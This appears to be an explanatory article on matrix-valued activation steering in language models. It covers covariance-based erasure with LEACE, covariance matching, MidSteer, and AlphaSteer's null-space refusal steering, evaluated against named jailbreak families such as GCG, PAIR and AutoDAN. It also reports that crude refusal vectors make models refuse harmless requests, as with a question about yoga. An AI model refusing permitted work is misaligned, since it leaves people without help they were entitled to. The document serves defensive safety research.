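# Scaling matrix-valued activation interventions to frontier-size models

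## What is a matrix-valued activation intervention?

As a large language model processes text, it holds a long list of numbers for each piece of that text. An activation intervention changes those numbers while the model runs. The simplest kind adds the same fixed list of numbers each time. A matrix-valued intervention multiplies the model's list by a matrix, so the change depends on the numbers already in the list. Researchers use both kinds to control a model's behaviour without retraining it, for example to make it refuse dangerous requests or to keep a person's gender from affecting how a classifier labels their biography.

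The matrix usually comes from statistics of the model's activations, mainly how they vary together. It is easy to compute for a small model. In a large model, each activation vector has thousands of entries and the matrix has tens of millions, so it is unclear whether anyone can estimate and apply it with little compute, or whether the shortcuts that reduce the compute also allow unsafe behaviour to return.

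### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The pieces of text are tokens: words or fragments of words. A transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, looks up a vector for each token and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. The usual description of what happens there comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer reads from a running vector and adds its own result back to it:

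x′ = x + F(x)

Here x is the running vector when it reaches the layer, and F is what the layer computes. Elhage and colleagues call the running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer, and its number of coordinates, d, is the hidden width.

Information that one layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer removes it, so an edit at a single layer can affect every later layer. The individual coordinates have no special status, because rotating the whole space and the model's weights to match would give exactly the same behaviour. Meaning is carried by directions and by subspaces (the flat regions that several directions span), so the methods below all work with directions.

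Hidden width ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, according to Elhage and colleagues. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from 2026 with 1.6 trillion parameters, has a width of 7,168, according to the architecture notes in *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. It has several parallel residual streams, which it blends into one vector of width d at the input to each layer (DeepSeek-AI, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4*). The size of the mixing matrices suggests there are four streams. Most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to such models, as *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out. An intervention on the blended input acts on 7,168 coordinates, but one on the full state would act on 28,672.

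### Steering with a vector

To steer a model, a researcher first needs a direction that represents the behaviour. In the standard method, difference in means, the researcher runs the model on two sets of prompts that differ in the property of interest, averages the activations recorded for each set, and subtracts one average from the other.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They computed one candidate vector for each layer and each token position after the instruction, then kept the candidate that worked best on a separate validation set. Adding this steering vector r to the activations at its own layer, at every token, gives

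h′ = h + r

Adding the vector made chat models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Adding a steering vector takes little extra memory. For a typical model with 7 billion parameters and a context of about 4,000 tokens, *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) puts it at roughly 0.02% of what the model already uses to store its context. But the method adds the same vector to every activation. If a layer computes Wh + b, adding a steering vector amounts to changing the constant b and leaving W alone, as *Why Steering Works* (2026) shows. The activations for the yoga question and for a question about bombs both move by r. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the central weakness of refusal vectors, because a vector strong enough to stop malicious prompts also causes refusals and worse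 answers on benign ones.

### Steering with a matrix

A matrix-valued intervention has the form

h′ = Mh + b

where M is a d-by-d matrix and b is an optional constant. The activation moves by (M − I)h + b, where I is the identity matrix, the one that leaves every vector as it is. Two different activations can therefore move by different amounts, or in opposite directions, or one of them can stay still.

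The simplest case needs no more data than a steering vector does. Rescale r to length one and call the result r̂. The number r̂ᵀh measures how far h extends along r̂, and

h′ = h − r̂r̂ᵀh

takes that part away. Arditi and colleagues call this directional ablation. Anything already perpendicular to r̂ passes through untouched. Subtracting the same part twice gives a mirror reflection, which turns a concept into its opposite; Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, start from that operation in their theory of how to swap concepts. *Angular Steering* (2025) generalises addition and ablation as rotations within a plane.

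All of these use only one or two directions, so applying them doesn't require storing a full matrix. A richer matrix may be useful when a behaviour does not fit in one direction. Refusal may be such a case, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes the account that a single direction controls it. A full matrix is also needed to match the spread of two groups of activations as well as their averages. If only the averages need to match, a plain translation is the smallest change that works, as Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) proved in *Representation Surgery*.

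### Covariance, eigenvectors and projectors

Building such a matrix means finding out which directions the activations use. The variance of each coordinate on its own will not settle this, since the coordinates are arbitrary. What matters is how they vary together. If the activations have mean μ, their covariance matrix is

S = average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ

The entry in row i and column j measures how coordinates i and j vary together around their means. Skipping the mean subtraction gives the second-moment matrix, R = average of hhᵀ, which equals S + μμᵀ. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (Postmus and Abreu, 2024) calls R a correlation matrix, while Sheng and colleagues use "non-central covariance" for the sum of hhᵀ, not divided by the number of activations.

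An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it is scaled. The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are mutually perpendicular, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the activations along its eigenvector. The number of nonzero eigenvalues is the rank of the covariance matrix, which is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary.

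The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For a covariance matrix, this is the largest eigenvalue. Engineers also track the spectral norm when designing models. *DeepSeek-V4* keeps it at or below 1 for the matrices that mix its residual streams, because earlier versions without this limit often became unstable in training when many layers were stacked.

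A projector is a matrix that keeps the part of a vector inside a subspace and removes the rest, so applying it a second time changes nothing. An orthogonal projector removes the part perpendicular to the subspace, which gives the nearest point in it. An oblique projector removes a part along directions that are not all perpendicular to the subspace, so it can lengthen a vector, which an orthogonal projector never does.

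### A two-dimensional example

Suppose d is 2 and the model produces only four activations, (4, 4), (−4, −4), (2, −2) and (−2, 2). Their mean is zero, so the covariance matrix equals the second-moment matrix, which has rows (10, 6) and (6, 10). Its eigenvectors are along (1, 1), with eigenvalue 16, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 4, so the activations vary mostly along (1, 1).

Now take a new activation, h = (4, 2). It splits into (3, 3) along the first eigenvector and (1, −1) along the second.

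Adding the steering vector (1, 1) moves the activation h = (4, 2) to (5, 3). The orthogonal projector onto the first diagonal, the direction of (1, 1), keeps the part (3, 3) and discards the part (1, −1). A soft projector shrinks each part by its own factor. Conceptors, the steering matrices that Postmus and Abreu use, set this factor to λ/(λ + c), where λ is the eigenvalue for that part's direction and c is a constant that the user picks. With eigenvalues 16 and 4 and c = 4, the factors are 16/20 = 0.8 and 4/8 = 0.5, so h becomes 0.8 × (3, 3) + 0.5 × (1, −1) = (2.9, 1.9).

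A second activation, (1, 3), shows how vector and matrix interventions differ. The table also includes an oblique projector that moves points horizontally onto the same diagonal.

| Intervention | (4, 2) becomes | (1, 3) becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add (1, 1) | (5, 3) | (2, 4) |
| Orthogonal projection | (3, 3) | (2, 2) |
| Oblique projection | (2, 2) | (3, 3) |
| Soft projection | (2.9, 1.9) | (1.1, 2.1) |

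Addition moves both points by (1, 1). The orthogonal projector moves the first by (−1, 1) and the second in the opposite direction, by (1, −1).

Subtracting the mean can change which directions a method keeps. Shifting all four original activations by (10, −10) leaves the covariance unchanged, but the second-moment matrix R then has eigenvalue 204 along (1, −1) and still 16 along (1, 1). A method that keeps only the leading eigenvector of R would therefore keep (1, −1), the direction with the least variance.

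### Why safety researchers want them

Matrix-valued interventions are attractive mainly because they can be selective. Sheng and colleagues learn a matrix whose output is close to zero on benign activations and close to the refusal vector on malicious ones, so that only the malicious ones change substantially. To remove a concept, *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) uses the covariance to find the edit that hides the concept from every linear classifier while changing activations least on average. This edit is generally an oblique projection. Gaintseva and colleagues also aim to limit side effects, since naive steering often disturbs features unrelated to the target. None of these methods requires further training of the model.

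It is less clear that steering is the best tool for general control. On AxBench, a benchmark that compares ways of steering a model towards a concept, methods that edit activations did worse than writing an instruction in the prompt, as Wu acknowledges. Wu's case for these methods rests on suppression, where a trained intervention kept working under prompt-based jailbreaks that defeated a prompted instruction. That intervention did not use a matrix built on a covariance, so the result supports the general approach more than the methods here.

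### Too many entries, too little data

At DeepSeek-V4-Pro's width of 7,168, a matrix has about 51 million entries. A covariance matrix is symmetric, so only about 26 million of these are distinct. Arditi and colleagues used 256 training prompts, a typical amount for a steering vector. With one activation per prompt, that would supply about 1.8 million numbers at this width, which is plenty to estimate an average with 7,168 coordinates but far too few to determine 26 million unknowns.

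A second-moment matrix from 256 activations has rank at most 256, so at least 6,912 of its 7,168 eigenvalues are zero. The model may well use many of the corresponding directions on other prompts, but an eigenvalue is zero whether the model never uses that direction or the sample happened to miss it. Postmus and Abreu list the need for more data points among the limitations of their method.

Real activations may be simpler than the number of entries suggests. Elhage and colleagues found that the vectors large models use to represent tokens at input and output are concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions. If middle-layer activations behave similarly, a few hundred directions could capture most of what matters. However, the finding covers only the input and output vectors, and a direction with little variance can still matter for safety.

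### Three kinds of error

Any matrix that someone actually applies differs from the ideal one, and the difference has three sources.

Sampling error is the gap between the covariance of the collected activations and the covariance of all the activations the model would produce in use. In the example, suppose the researcher had collected only (4, 4) and (−4, −4). The estimated matrix would have rows (16, 16) and (16, 16), with eigenvalue 32 along the first diagonal and zero along the second. The soft projector would then send (4, 2) to about (2.67, 2.67) instead of the correct (2.9, 1.9). Collecting more activations from the same source reduces this error, but it does not help if the prompts were unlike those the model will receive in use.

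Compression error comes from replacing the matrix with a smaller approximation. Keeping 100 eigenvectors at width 7,168 requires storing about 717,000 numbers instead of 51 million. In the example, keeping only the first eigenvector drops the eigenvalue 4, so the compressed covariance differs from the true one by 4 in spectral norm, and the soft projector returns (2.4, 2.4). Only a larger approximation reduces this error, so collecting more data doesn't help.

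Numerical error arises because computers do arithmetic with a limited number of digits. A covariance is vulnerable to it because it is a very long sum. BF16, a 16-bit format common in model training, keeps eight significant binary digits, so a running total that reaches 256 stays there no matter how many times the program adds 1. To guard against the same problem in training, the system described in *DeepSeek-V4* sends gradients between processors in BF16 but adds them up in the 32-bit format FP32.

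The total error in the covariance, measured in spectral norm, is at most the sum of the three errors, so we can set a separate limit for each. If sampling error is already ten times the compression error, doubling the memory for a better approximation will barely change the result.

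## How do concept erasure and moment matching use the covariance?

Concept erasure edits activations so that a classifier can't tell from them whether the concept was present. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) does this for linear classifiers. For a concept with two classes, such as harmful and harmless, the finished edit needs only two vectors, even though LEACE's formula contains the full d-by-d covariance matrix, which is large at a width of 7,168. Methods that also match the spread of two groups of activations can't be reduced to two vectors in this way.

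### The condition for erasure

Suppose each activation h has a concept label z, a list of k numbers with a 1 for its class and 0 for the others. The cross-covariance C is the d-by-k matrix of covariances between the d coordinates of h and the k entries of z. *LEACE* defines activations as linearly guarding a concept if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of z from h has a lower average loss than the best constant guess. A loss is convex if the loss of an averaged prediction never exceeds the average of the separate losses.

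The central theorem is that an affine map h′ = Mh + b achieves linear guardedness exactly when

MC = 0

Because the loss is convex, replacing a linear predictor's predictions within each class by their average does not increase the loss. Since the predictor is linear, that average equals its prediction at the class mean. If all the class means are equal, every class then gets the same prediction, so a constant prediction does at least as well as the original predictor.

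For the converse, suppose the best constant guess, which gives each class j its overall frequency p_j, is optimal under cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. Then the derivative of the loss with respect to the predictor's weights must be zero. For class j, this derivative is the average of (p_j − z_j)h, which is minus the covariance between h and z_j, so the whole cross-covariance C is zero. Column j of C also equals p_j(μ_j − μ), where μ_j is the mean of class j and μ is the overall mean, so C is zero exactly when the class means are equal. The map h′ = Mh + b changes C to MC, and b has no effect.

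The theorem covers linear classifiers trained with a convex loss, but other threshold rules may still separate the classes better than chance. Suppose a coordinate takes the values −1, −1, −1 and 3 in one class and 1, 1, 1 and −3 in the other. Both means are zero, so logistic regression gives the coordinate zero weight. Yet a rule that checks only the coordinate's sign labels three in four activations correctly.

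The theorem also rules out soft projectors as erasers. A matrix that shrinks every direction without deleting any is invertible, so it cannot map a nonzero C to zero. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) shows that when a conceptor is used to suppress a direction, a newly fitted linear readout can undo the shrinking by changing its weights and bias.

### Whiten, project, unwhiten

Many matrices satisfy MC = 0, including the matrix of zeros. LEACE picks the map that moves activations least, measured by mean squared distance. It does so in three steps:

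1. Subtract the mean μ and multiply by W = S^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the covariance. This is whitening: afterwards the activations have variance 1 in every direction.
2. Remove the part of the result that lies in the space spanned by the columns of WC, which are the whitened concept directions.
3. Multiply by the inverse of W to restore the original spread, then add the mean back.

As a single formula,

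M = I − W⁻¹PW, b = μ − Mμ

where P is the orthogonal projector onto the columns of WC. If the activations never vary in some directions, S has no inverse. The formula then uses pseudo-inverses, which invert only the nonzero part, and leaves the other directions alone.

Whitening is useful because perpendicular directions in the raw space can still be correlated. In the whitened space, directions are perpendicular exactly when they are uncorrelated, so the projection in step 2 removes only what correlates with the concept. Each coordinate of the output is then as close to the original as any concept-free linear combination can be. This holds for each coordinate separately, so the same map is optimal for any weighting of the coordinates.

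An example in an appendix to *LEACE* has four activations. Two of them, (1, 2) and (−1, 0), have one label, while (1, 0) and (−1, −2) have the other. The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so only the second coordinate differs on average. The smallest orthogonal projection that erases the label sets the second coordinate to zero, for a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces the second coordinate with a copy of the first, for a mean squared change of 1. The first coordinate carries no information about the label but partly predicts the second, so LEACE can use it to restore part of the second coordinate.

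### Two vectors instead of a matrix

Multiplying out the formula makes the square roots disappear:

M = I − C(CᵀS⁻¹C)⁺CᵀS⁻¹

Here the superscript + marks a pseudo-inverse of a small k-by-k matrix. M is the identity minus a correction whose rank is at most k − 1, because the columns of C add up to zero. With two classes, both columns are multiples of the difference in means r, which is the ordinary steering vector. Let u be the solution of the linear system Su = r. Then

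h′ = h − r · uᵀ(h − μ) / (uᵀr)

The score uᵀ(h − μ) is, up to scale, the best linear prediction of the label from h. The edit subtracts a multiple of r proportional to this score. In the four-point example, S has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), r is (0, 2) and u is (−2, 2). The activation (1, 2) has a score of 2, so the edit subtracts (0, 1) and gives (1, 1).

At width 7,168, the two vectors hold 14,336 numbers in total, compared with 51 million for M. A concept with k classes needs at most k − 1 such pairs of vectors. Solving the system still requires a good enough estimate of S, so the saving is mostly in storing and applying the edit.

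Any other vector v can replace u, provided that vᵀr is not zero, and the new matrix will still send r to zero and erase the concept. Choosing v = r gives the orthogonal projection. Whether the erasure works therefore depends only on the cross-covariance, while the covariance determines how little else changes. This distinction becomes important when the covariance is wrong or truncated.

The gain from using the covariance depends on the direction of r. If r̂ is r rescaled to length one, the orthogonal projection has a mean squared change of r̂ᵀSr̂ (for activations with zero mean), while LEACE has 1/(r̂ᵀS⁻¹r̂), which is never larger. For the earlier covariance with rows (10, 6) and (6, 10) and a concept along the first coordinate axis, the mean squared change is 10 for the projection and 6.4 for LEACE. For a concept along either eigenvector, LEACE is the same as the projection.

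### What LEACE did in experiments

The original experiments date from 2023 and use models small by current standards. In the first experiment, Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the final-layer activations of BERT, an early language model, on short biographies labelled with gender and profession. LEACE was the only method that reduced gender classifiers to chance accuracy with a small edit. RLACE, which searches for a projection by gradient descent, came close but was about 100 times slower.

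The effect on bias was more mixed. A profession classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3% on the erased activations. Its gender gap, the typical difference between men and women in how often it recognised their true profession, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers refitted the classifier to the erased activations, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. LEACE equalises the mean activations for men and women overall but not within each profession, so a refitted classifier can still use the remaining differences.

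A second experiment removed part-of-speech information, with 18 tags, from one BERT layer at a time. The older method INLP (iterative nullspace projection) trains a linear classifier, projects out the directions it uses and repeats. After 20 rounds it had deleted 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one. LEACE deleted 17, as the rank formula predicts. The damage to the model's predictions peaked at layer 6 with INLP but at layer 11 with LEACE, so the choice of method also changed the experiment's conclusion.

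The third experiment erased parts of speech at every layer, which *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing. Maps fitted on the unedited model could fail, because an edit at one layer changes what later layers receive. The procedure therefore fits and applies each layer's map before fitting the next one on the resulting activations. The experiment used about 4.2 million tokens to fit the maps and compared LEACE with SAL (spectral attribute removal), which orthogonally projects out the columns of C without using the covariance. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column is the loss from guessing tokens by frequency alone.

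| Model | No edit | Random subspace removed | LEACE | SAL | Frequency guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

LEACE and SAL both satisfy MC = 0, so most of the difference between their results probably comes from LEACE's use of the covariance, though SAL also omits the constant b. On LLaMA 7B, LEACE damaged the language model, while SAL made it do worse than frequency guessing. On three of the four Pythia models tested, LEACE also did worse than that baseline. Parts of speech are an unusually broad concept to remove, and Belrose and colleagues asked for tests on narrower ones.

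Even when erasure moves activations as little as possible, it harms a task that shares directions with the erased concept. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure this interference by erasing one concept with LEACE and checking how much worse a probe recovers another. They then transform the activations to separate the two concepts before erasing one. Across several datasets and erasure methods, this raised accuracy on the worst-served group by an average of 21.89 points, with similar leakage of the erased concept.

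### Matching the spread as well as the mean

Erasure is the wrong goal for some behaviours. Singh and colleagues point out that erasing the distinction between toxic and ordinary text might make a model produce more toxic text, so they instead move activations from a source class to a target class. A translation is enough to match the class means, but the two classes may still differ in how they spread around those means. For example, gender-labelled biographies can still cluster by gender after the means are matched.

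To remove that difference too, the map has to turn the source covariance S₁ into the target covariance S₂. In one dimension this is a rescaling: if the source variance is 4 and the target variance is 9, multiply by 1.5. In many dimensions the equation AS₁Aᵀ = S₂ has many solutions, which differ by rotations. The one that moves activations least is

A = S₁^(−1/2) (S₁^(1/2) S₂ S₁^(1/2))^(1/2) S₁^(−1/2), b = μ₂ − Aμ₁

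This map also moves one Gaussian distribution onto another with the smallest possible average squared distance between each point's old and new positions. Singh and colleagues prove that after the map is applied, two activations from the same class are on average as far apart as two from different classes.

The formula does not reduce to a few vectors, because A can be the identity plus a low-rank correction only if S₂ − S₁ also has low rank, and two estimated covariances usually differ in every direction. The derivation also assumes that both covariances have full rank, but a covariance estimated from 256 activations cannot have full rank at a width of 7,168.

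Unlike LEACE, the method edits only the source class, so it needs a way to recognise that class. For the biographies, a small neural network did this with 96.8% accuracy. Singh and colleagues then trained profession classifiers on the edited activations and measured the gender gap:

| Model | No edit | LEACE | Means matched | Means and covariances matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 0.155 | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.093 |
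| GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.093 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.143 | 0.133 | 0.139 | 0.085 |

Matching the covariances gave the smallest gap on all three models and reduced profession accuracy by at most 1.6 points. LEACE's small effect on BERT is consistent with the result for the refitted classifier in the original LEACE experiment. However, the Llama 2 result provides little evidence about large matrices, because the researchers first cut its activations to 768 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance.

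Matching covariances as well as means did not always help. In a test of dialect bias in sentiment classification, matching the means alone worked about as well. In a test of toxicity in text from GPT-2 Large, the proportion of completions that an automatic scorer rated toxic fell from 25% to 16% with matched means and to 9% with matched covariances as well. The method edited only activations closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. Editing every activation cut the figure to 3%, but it raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on ordinary Wikipedia articles from 22.6 to 54.0, compared with 24.2 for the selective edit. Limiting which activations are edited therefore prevents much of the harm to the model's predictions on ordinary text.

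### Ordinary steering as a special case

Directional ablation subtracts the part of h along the steering vector. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva et al.) proves that LEACE becomes ablation when the activations have zero mean and identity covariance, because then u = r in the two-vector formula. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. Ablation still erases the concept linearly, since it sends r to zero, but it generally changes the activations more than it needs to.

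LEACE-Switch extends LEACE from erasing concepts to swapping them. It doubles the correction, so the cross-covariance changes sign instead of vanishing. When the covariance is the identity, this is the familiar mirror reflection. The drawback is that a reflection works in both directions, so an edit that turns horses into motorcycles also turns motorcycles into horses.

MidSteer avoids this by giving the two concepts separate labels. Let c₁ and c₂ be the covariances of the activations with the source and target labels, and let u now solve Su = c₁. The smallest edit that gives the source concept the target's cross-covariance is

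h′ = h + (c₂ − c₁) · uᵀ(h − μ) / (uᵀc₁)

The detector responds only to the source concept, and the edit adds the difference between the two concepts in proportion to the detector's score. Setting c₂ to zero gives LEACE again. The correction still has rank one. Only c₁ and c₂ depend on the concepts, so Gaintseva and colleagues estimate S once per model and reuse it.

They tested the horse-to-motorcycle edit on SDXL, an image generator, and scored how well each image matched the word "motorcycle". On prompts for horses, all three methods raised the score from 49 to about 69. On prompts for motorcycles, where nothing should have changed, MidSteer left the score at 70.7, but the reflection cut it to 52.9 and LEACE-Switch cut it to 53.3.

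The safety results are less clear. On Llama-2-7B-chat, an edit from toxicity to helpfulness with the correction multiplied by 5 lowered the average toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 and left helpfulness unchanged. At a strength of 1, the value in the theorem, toxicity was 0.388, slightly above the unedited model. On Qwen2.5-14B, MidSteer lowered toxicity from 0.265 to 0.245 at best, about the same as LEACE-Switch's 0.244.

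Their erasure tests also show a gap between the theorem's guarantee and the model's output. Multiplying LEACE's correction by a strength β changes the cross-covariance from C to (1 − β)C, so only β = 1 gives linear guardedness. On Llama-2-7B, erasing the concept of horses with β = 1 only moved the score for horse content from 8.6 to 8.5 out of 10. With β = 3 the score fell to 0.2, but the cross-covariance was then −2C, so a linear classifier could detect the concept again with the sign reversed. The score for cow content on prompts about cows also fell, from 8.4 to 3.3. Erasure was more selective on Qwen2.5-14B, where β = 3 cut the horse score from 8.7 to 3.0 and barely changed the cow score.

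β = 1 probably did so little partly because these edits changed only the outputs of the attention layers. The residual stream still carried the word "horse" from the prompt, and the rest of each layer could still use it.

### What a nonlinear reader can still find

Linear guardedness requires only that the class means be equal. Suppose one class consists of (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and the other of (0, 3) and (0, −3). Both means are zero, so LEACE has nothing to remove, but comparing the absolute values of the two coordinates still separates the classes perfectly. A neural network can compute these values with one layer of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A linear classifier can then separate the classes using that layer's output.

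This happens in real networks. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports an experiment that used LEACE to erase the image background at layer 9 of DINOv2, an image model, while the model's weights could still change. Probes for the background were scored by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A linear probe refitted after the erasure scored 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98, and linear probes recovered the background within two layers. The class means were equal, but the class covariances still pointed in different directions, as in the example above. Matching the covariances, as Singh and colleagues do, would remove that difference, though higher moments could still differ.

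Belrose and colleagues anticipated the problem. They argued mainly that networks seem to encode many features in linear subspaces, so a linear edit may often be enough. They also doubted that nonlinear erasure could work in general. Earlier attempts used kernels, which are functions that measure similarity in a nonlinear way, and an eraser fitted with one kernel did not work well against others. In the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form. They conjectured that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no edit can stop every nonlinear predictor from recovering the concept without destroying other information. They left open whether networks would learn to get around a linear constraint during training, and the DINOv2 result suggests that they can.

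More recent nonlinear erasers do better than that conjecture might suggest, at least against the probes researchers have tried. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), three kinds of nonlinear probe predicted gender from edited biographies at most 3.1 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the more common gender, and the same probes still identified the profession at least 73.3% of the time. The margin was larger on one dialect task, at about 7 points. Neither result tests the conjecture, which concerns every possible probe.

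Stronger erasure tends to remove more dimensions. The method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) projects activations onto a smaller subspace, and the concept becomes steadily harder to recover as that subspace shrinks. Some nonlinear methods are also hard to use in a running model. Obliviator, for example, repeatedly removes predictive directions from a nonlinear feature space. The next layer of a language model takes exactly d coordinates as input, but *MANCE* (2026) notes that Obliviator's output may have a different number.

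## How do null-space methods confine steering to harmful prompts?

A null-space method adds a refusal vector to activations from harmful prompts and is meant to leave those from benign prompts unchanged. It finds directions along which benign activations have almost no component, then makes the change depend only on an activation's components along those directions. The main example is AlphaSteer (Sheng et al.). Its formula contains a full d-by-d matrix, but the matrix has rank one, so it can be stored and applied as two vectors.

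### From benign activations to a projector

AlphaSteer changes an activation h to

h′ = h + λΔh

where Δ is a d-by-d matrix and λ is a strength that the user sets. Δh should be near zero for benign prompts and near the refusal vector r for harmful ones. Sheng and colleagues compute r from harmful prompts alone, as the difference in means between those the model refused and those it answered, so r separates refusing from complying, and not harmful topics from harmless ones.

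The benign side of the construction has four steps:

1. Run the model on many benign prompts and record the activation at the last token of each. These activations are the columns of a matrix H_b.
2. Form the product H_bH_bᵀ, which is the second-moment matrix times the number of prompts.
3. Compute its eigenvectors. Those with eigenvalue zero span the null space, where no benign activation in the sample has any component.
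4. Build the orthogonal projector P onto those eigenvectors and require Δ to have the form Δ̃P, where Δ̃ is any d-by-d matrix.

Since PH_b = 0, ΔH_b = 0 for any Δ̃. P should be computed from the second-moment matrix rather than the covariance. If benign activations all shared a large constant component along some direction, the covariance would give that direction a small eigenvalue. P would then keep the direction, and Δ could push every benign activation by the same amount.

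In practice, the benign activations have no exact null space. Sheng and colleagues used about 14,000 benign prompts, more than the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state, so the sample almost certainly has some component in every direction. They therefore treat the smallest 60% of the eigenvalues as zero, which leaves the projector P with about 2,458 directions. The other 40% of directions held between 95.9% and 99.3% of the squared length of benign test activations, depending on the layer. The rest passes through P, so the guarantee is approximate and depends on the threshold the user sets.

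### Fitting the map to refusal

The harmful side is a regression. Let H_m hold the activations from N harmful prompts, and let R be a matrix of the same size in which every column is r. AlphaSteer chooses Δ̃ to minimise

‖Δ̃PH_m − R‖² + α‖Δ̃P‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The first term asks the map to turn each harmful activation into r, using only the part that P lets through. The second penalises large entries to limit overfitting. Setting the derivative to zero gives

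Δ = RH_mᵀP(PH_mH_mᵀP + αP)⁺

Sheng and colleagues set α = 10 and trained on 2,000 harmful prompts, half of them from the JailbreakV-28K collection. They excluded the attack families and questions used in their main test.

### The fitted matrix has rank one

Sheng and colleagues treat Δ as a full matrix and put the cost of applying it at the order of d² operations per layer. Their closed form allows something much cheaper. Because every column of R is r, we can write R = r1ᵀ, where 1 is a column of N ones. Substituting this into the solution gives

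Δ = rwᵀ, with w = (PH_mH_mᵀP + αP)⁺PH_m1

and the whole intervention becomes

h′ = h + λ(wᵀh)r

The linear score wᵀh sets how much of r to add. The update takes this form because each output coordinate i is a separate regression on the same inputs, and its target is the constant r_i on every harmful prompt. The solutions for different coordinates can therefore differ only by the factor r_i.

The derivation holds for any model, threshold or α, provided the target columns are identical. They are identical in the algorithm listed by Sheng and colleagues, which repeats r once for each harmful prompt. At a width of 4,096, the two vectors hold 8,192 numbers per layer, compared with 16.8 million for Δ, the same reduction as for a two-class LEACE edit. Finding w still requires the projector, which in turn requires a good estimate of the benign second-moment matrix.

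The vector w resembles the u that LEACE uses. If m and S_m are the mean and covariance of the harmful activations, then w is a multiple of

(PS_mP + (α/N)P)⁺Pm

This is the harmful mean, restricted to directions that benign activations hardly use and corrected for how the harmful activations spread within them.

For example, suppose the benign activations are (4, 4), (−4, −4), (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Their second-moment matrix has eigenvalue 16 along (1, 1) and 0.25 along (1, −1). If we treat the smaller eigenvalue as zero, P keeps only the direction (1, −1). With two harmful activations, (5, 1) and (3, −1), and α = 4, the formula gives w = (0.2, −0.2). Both harmful activations then score 0.8. The first two benign activations score 0, but the other two score 0.2 and −0.2 because the eigenvalue we treated as zero is actually 0.25.

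Because the score is negative, the edit pushes that activation slightly away from refusal. The method doesn't restrict scores to between 0 and 1. An activation with twice the component along w gets twice the push, whether or not its prompt is twice as harmful.

*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same projector for models that read images as well as text. Each target column is the activation of a safe refusal for one particular example, so the columns differ. The fitted matrix can then have a rank as high as the number of harmful examples, and two vectors are no longer enough to represent it.

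Sheng and colleagues tried replacing AlphaSteer's linear regression with a more flexible two-layer neural network on Llama-3.1-8B. The steered model stopped slightly more attacks, but it answered only 63.6% of a set of safe prompts that look unsafe, compared with 91.2% for the linear version. They suspect that the network overfitted.

### Results on seven jailbreak sets

Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The main experiment applied seven kinds of jailbreak to 100 harmful questions: AIM, AutoDAN, Cipher, GCG, Jailbroken, PAIR and ReNeLLM. GPT-4o judged whether each response was a refusal, and the defence rate is the percentage of responses judged to be refusals. The utility score averages four results: how often the model answers XSTest's safe but alarming-looking prompts, its win rate on AlpacaEval's general instructions, and its accuracy on two sets of maths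 problems.

Sheng and colleagues also tested the plain alternative, which adds r to every activation regardless of the prompt.

| Model | Measure | No steering | AlphaSteer | Always add r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Defence rate | 48.0 | 91.9 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Utility | 67.1 | 67.3 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Defence rate | 20.6 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Utility | 77.6 | 75.9 | 19.7 |
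| Gemma-2-9B | Defence rate | 24.7 | 98.2 | 99.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Utility | 63.8 | 62.4 | 2.4 |

(The seven separate rates for AlphaSteer on Llama average 92.7, slightly above the printed 91.9.)

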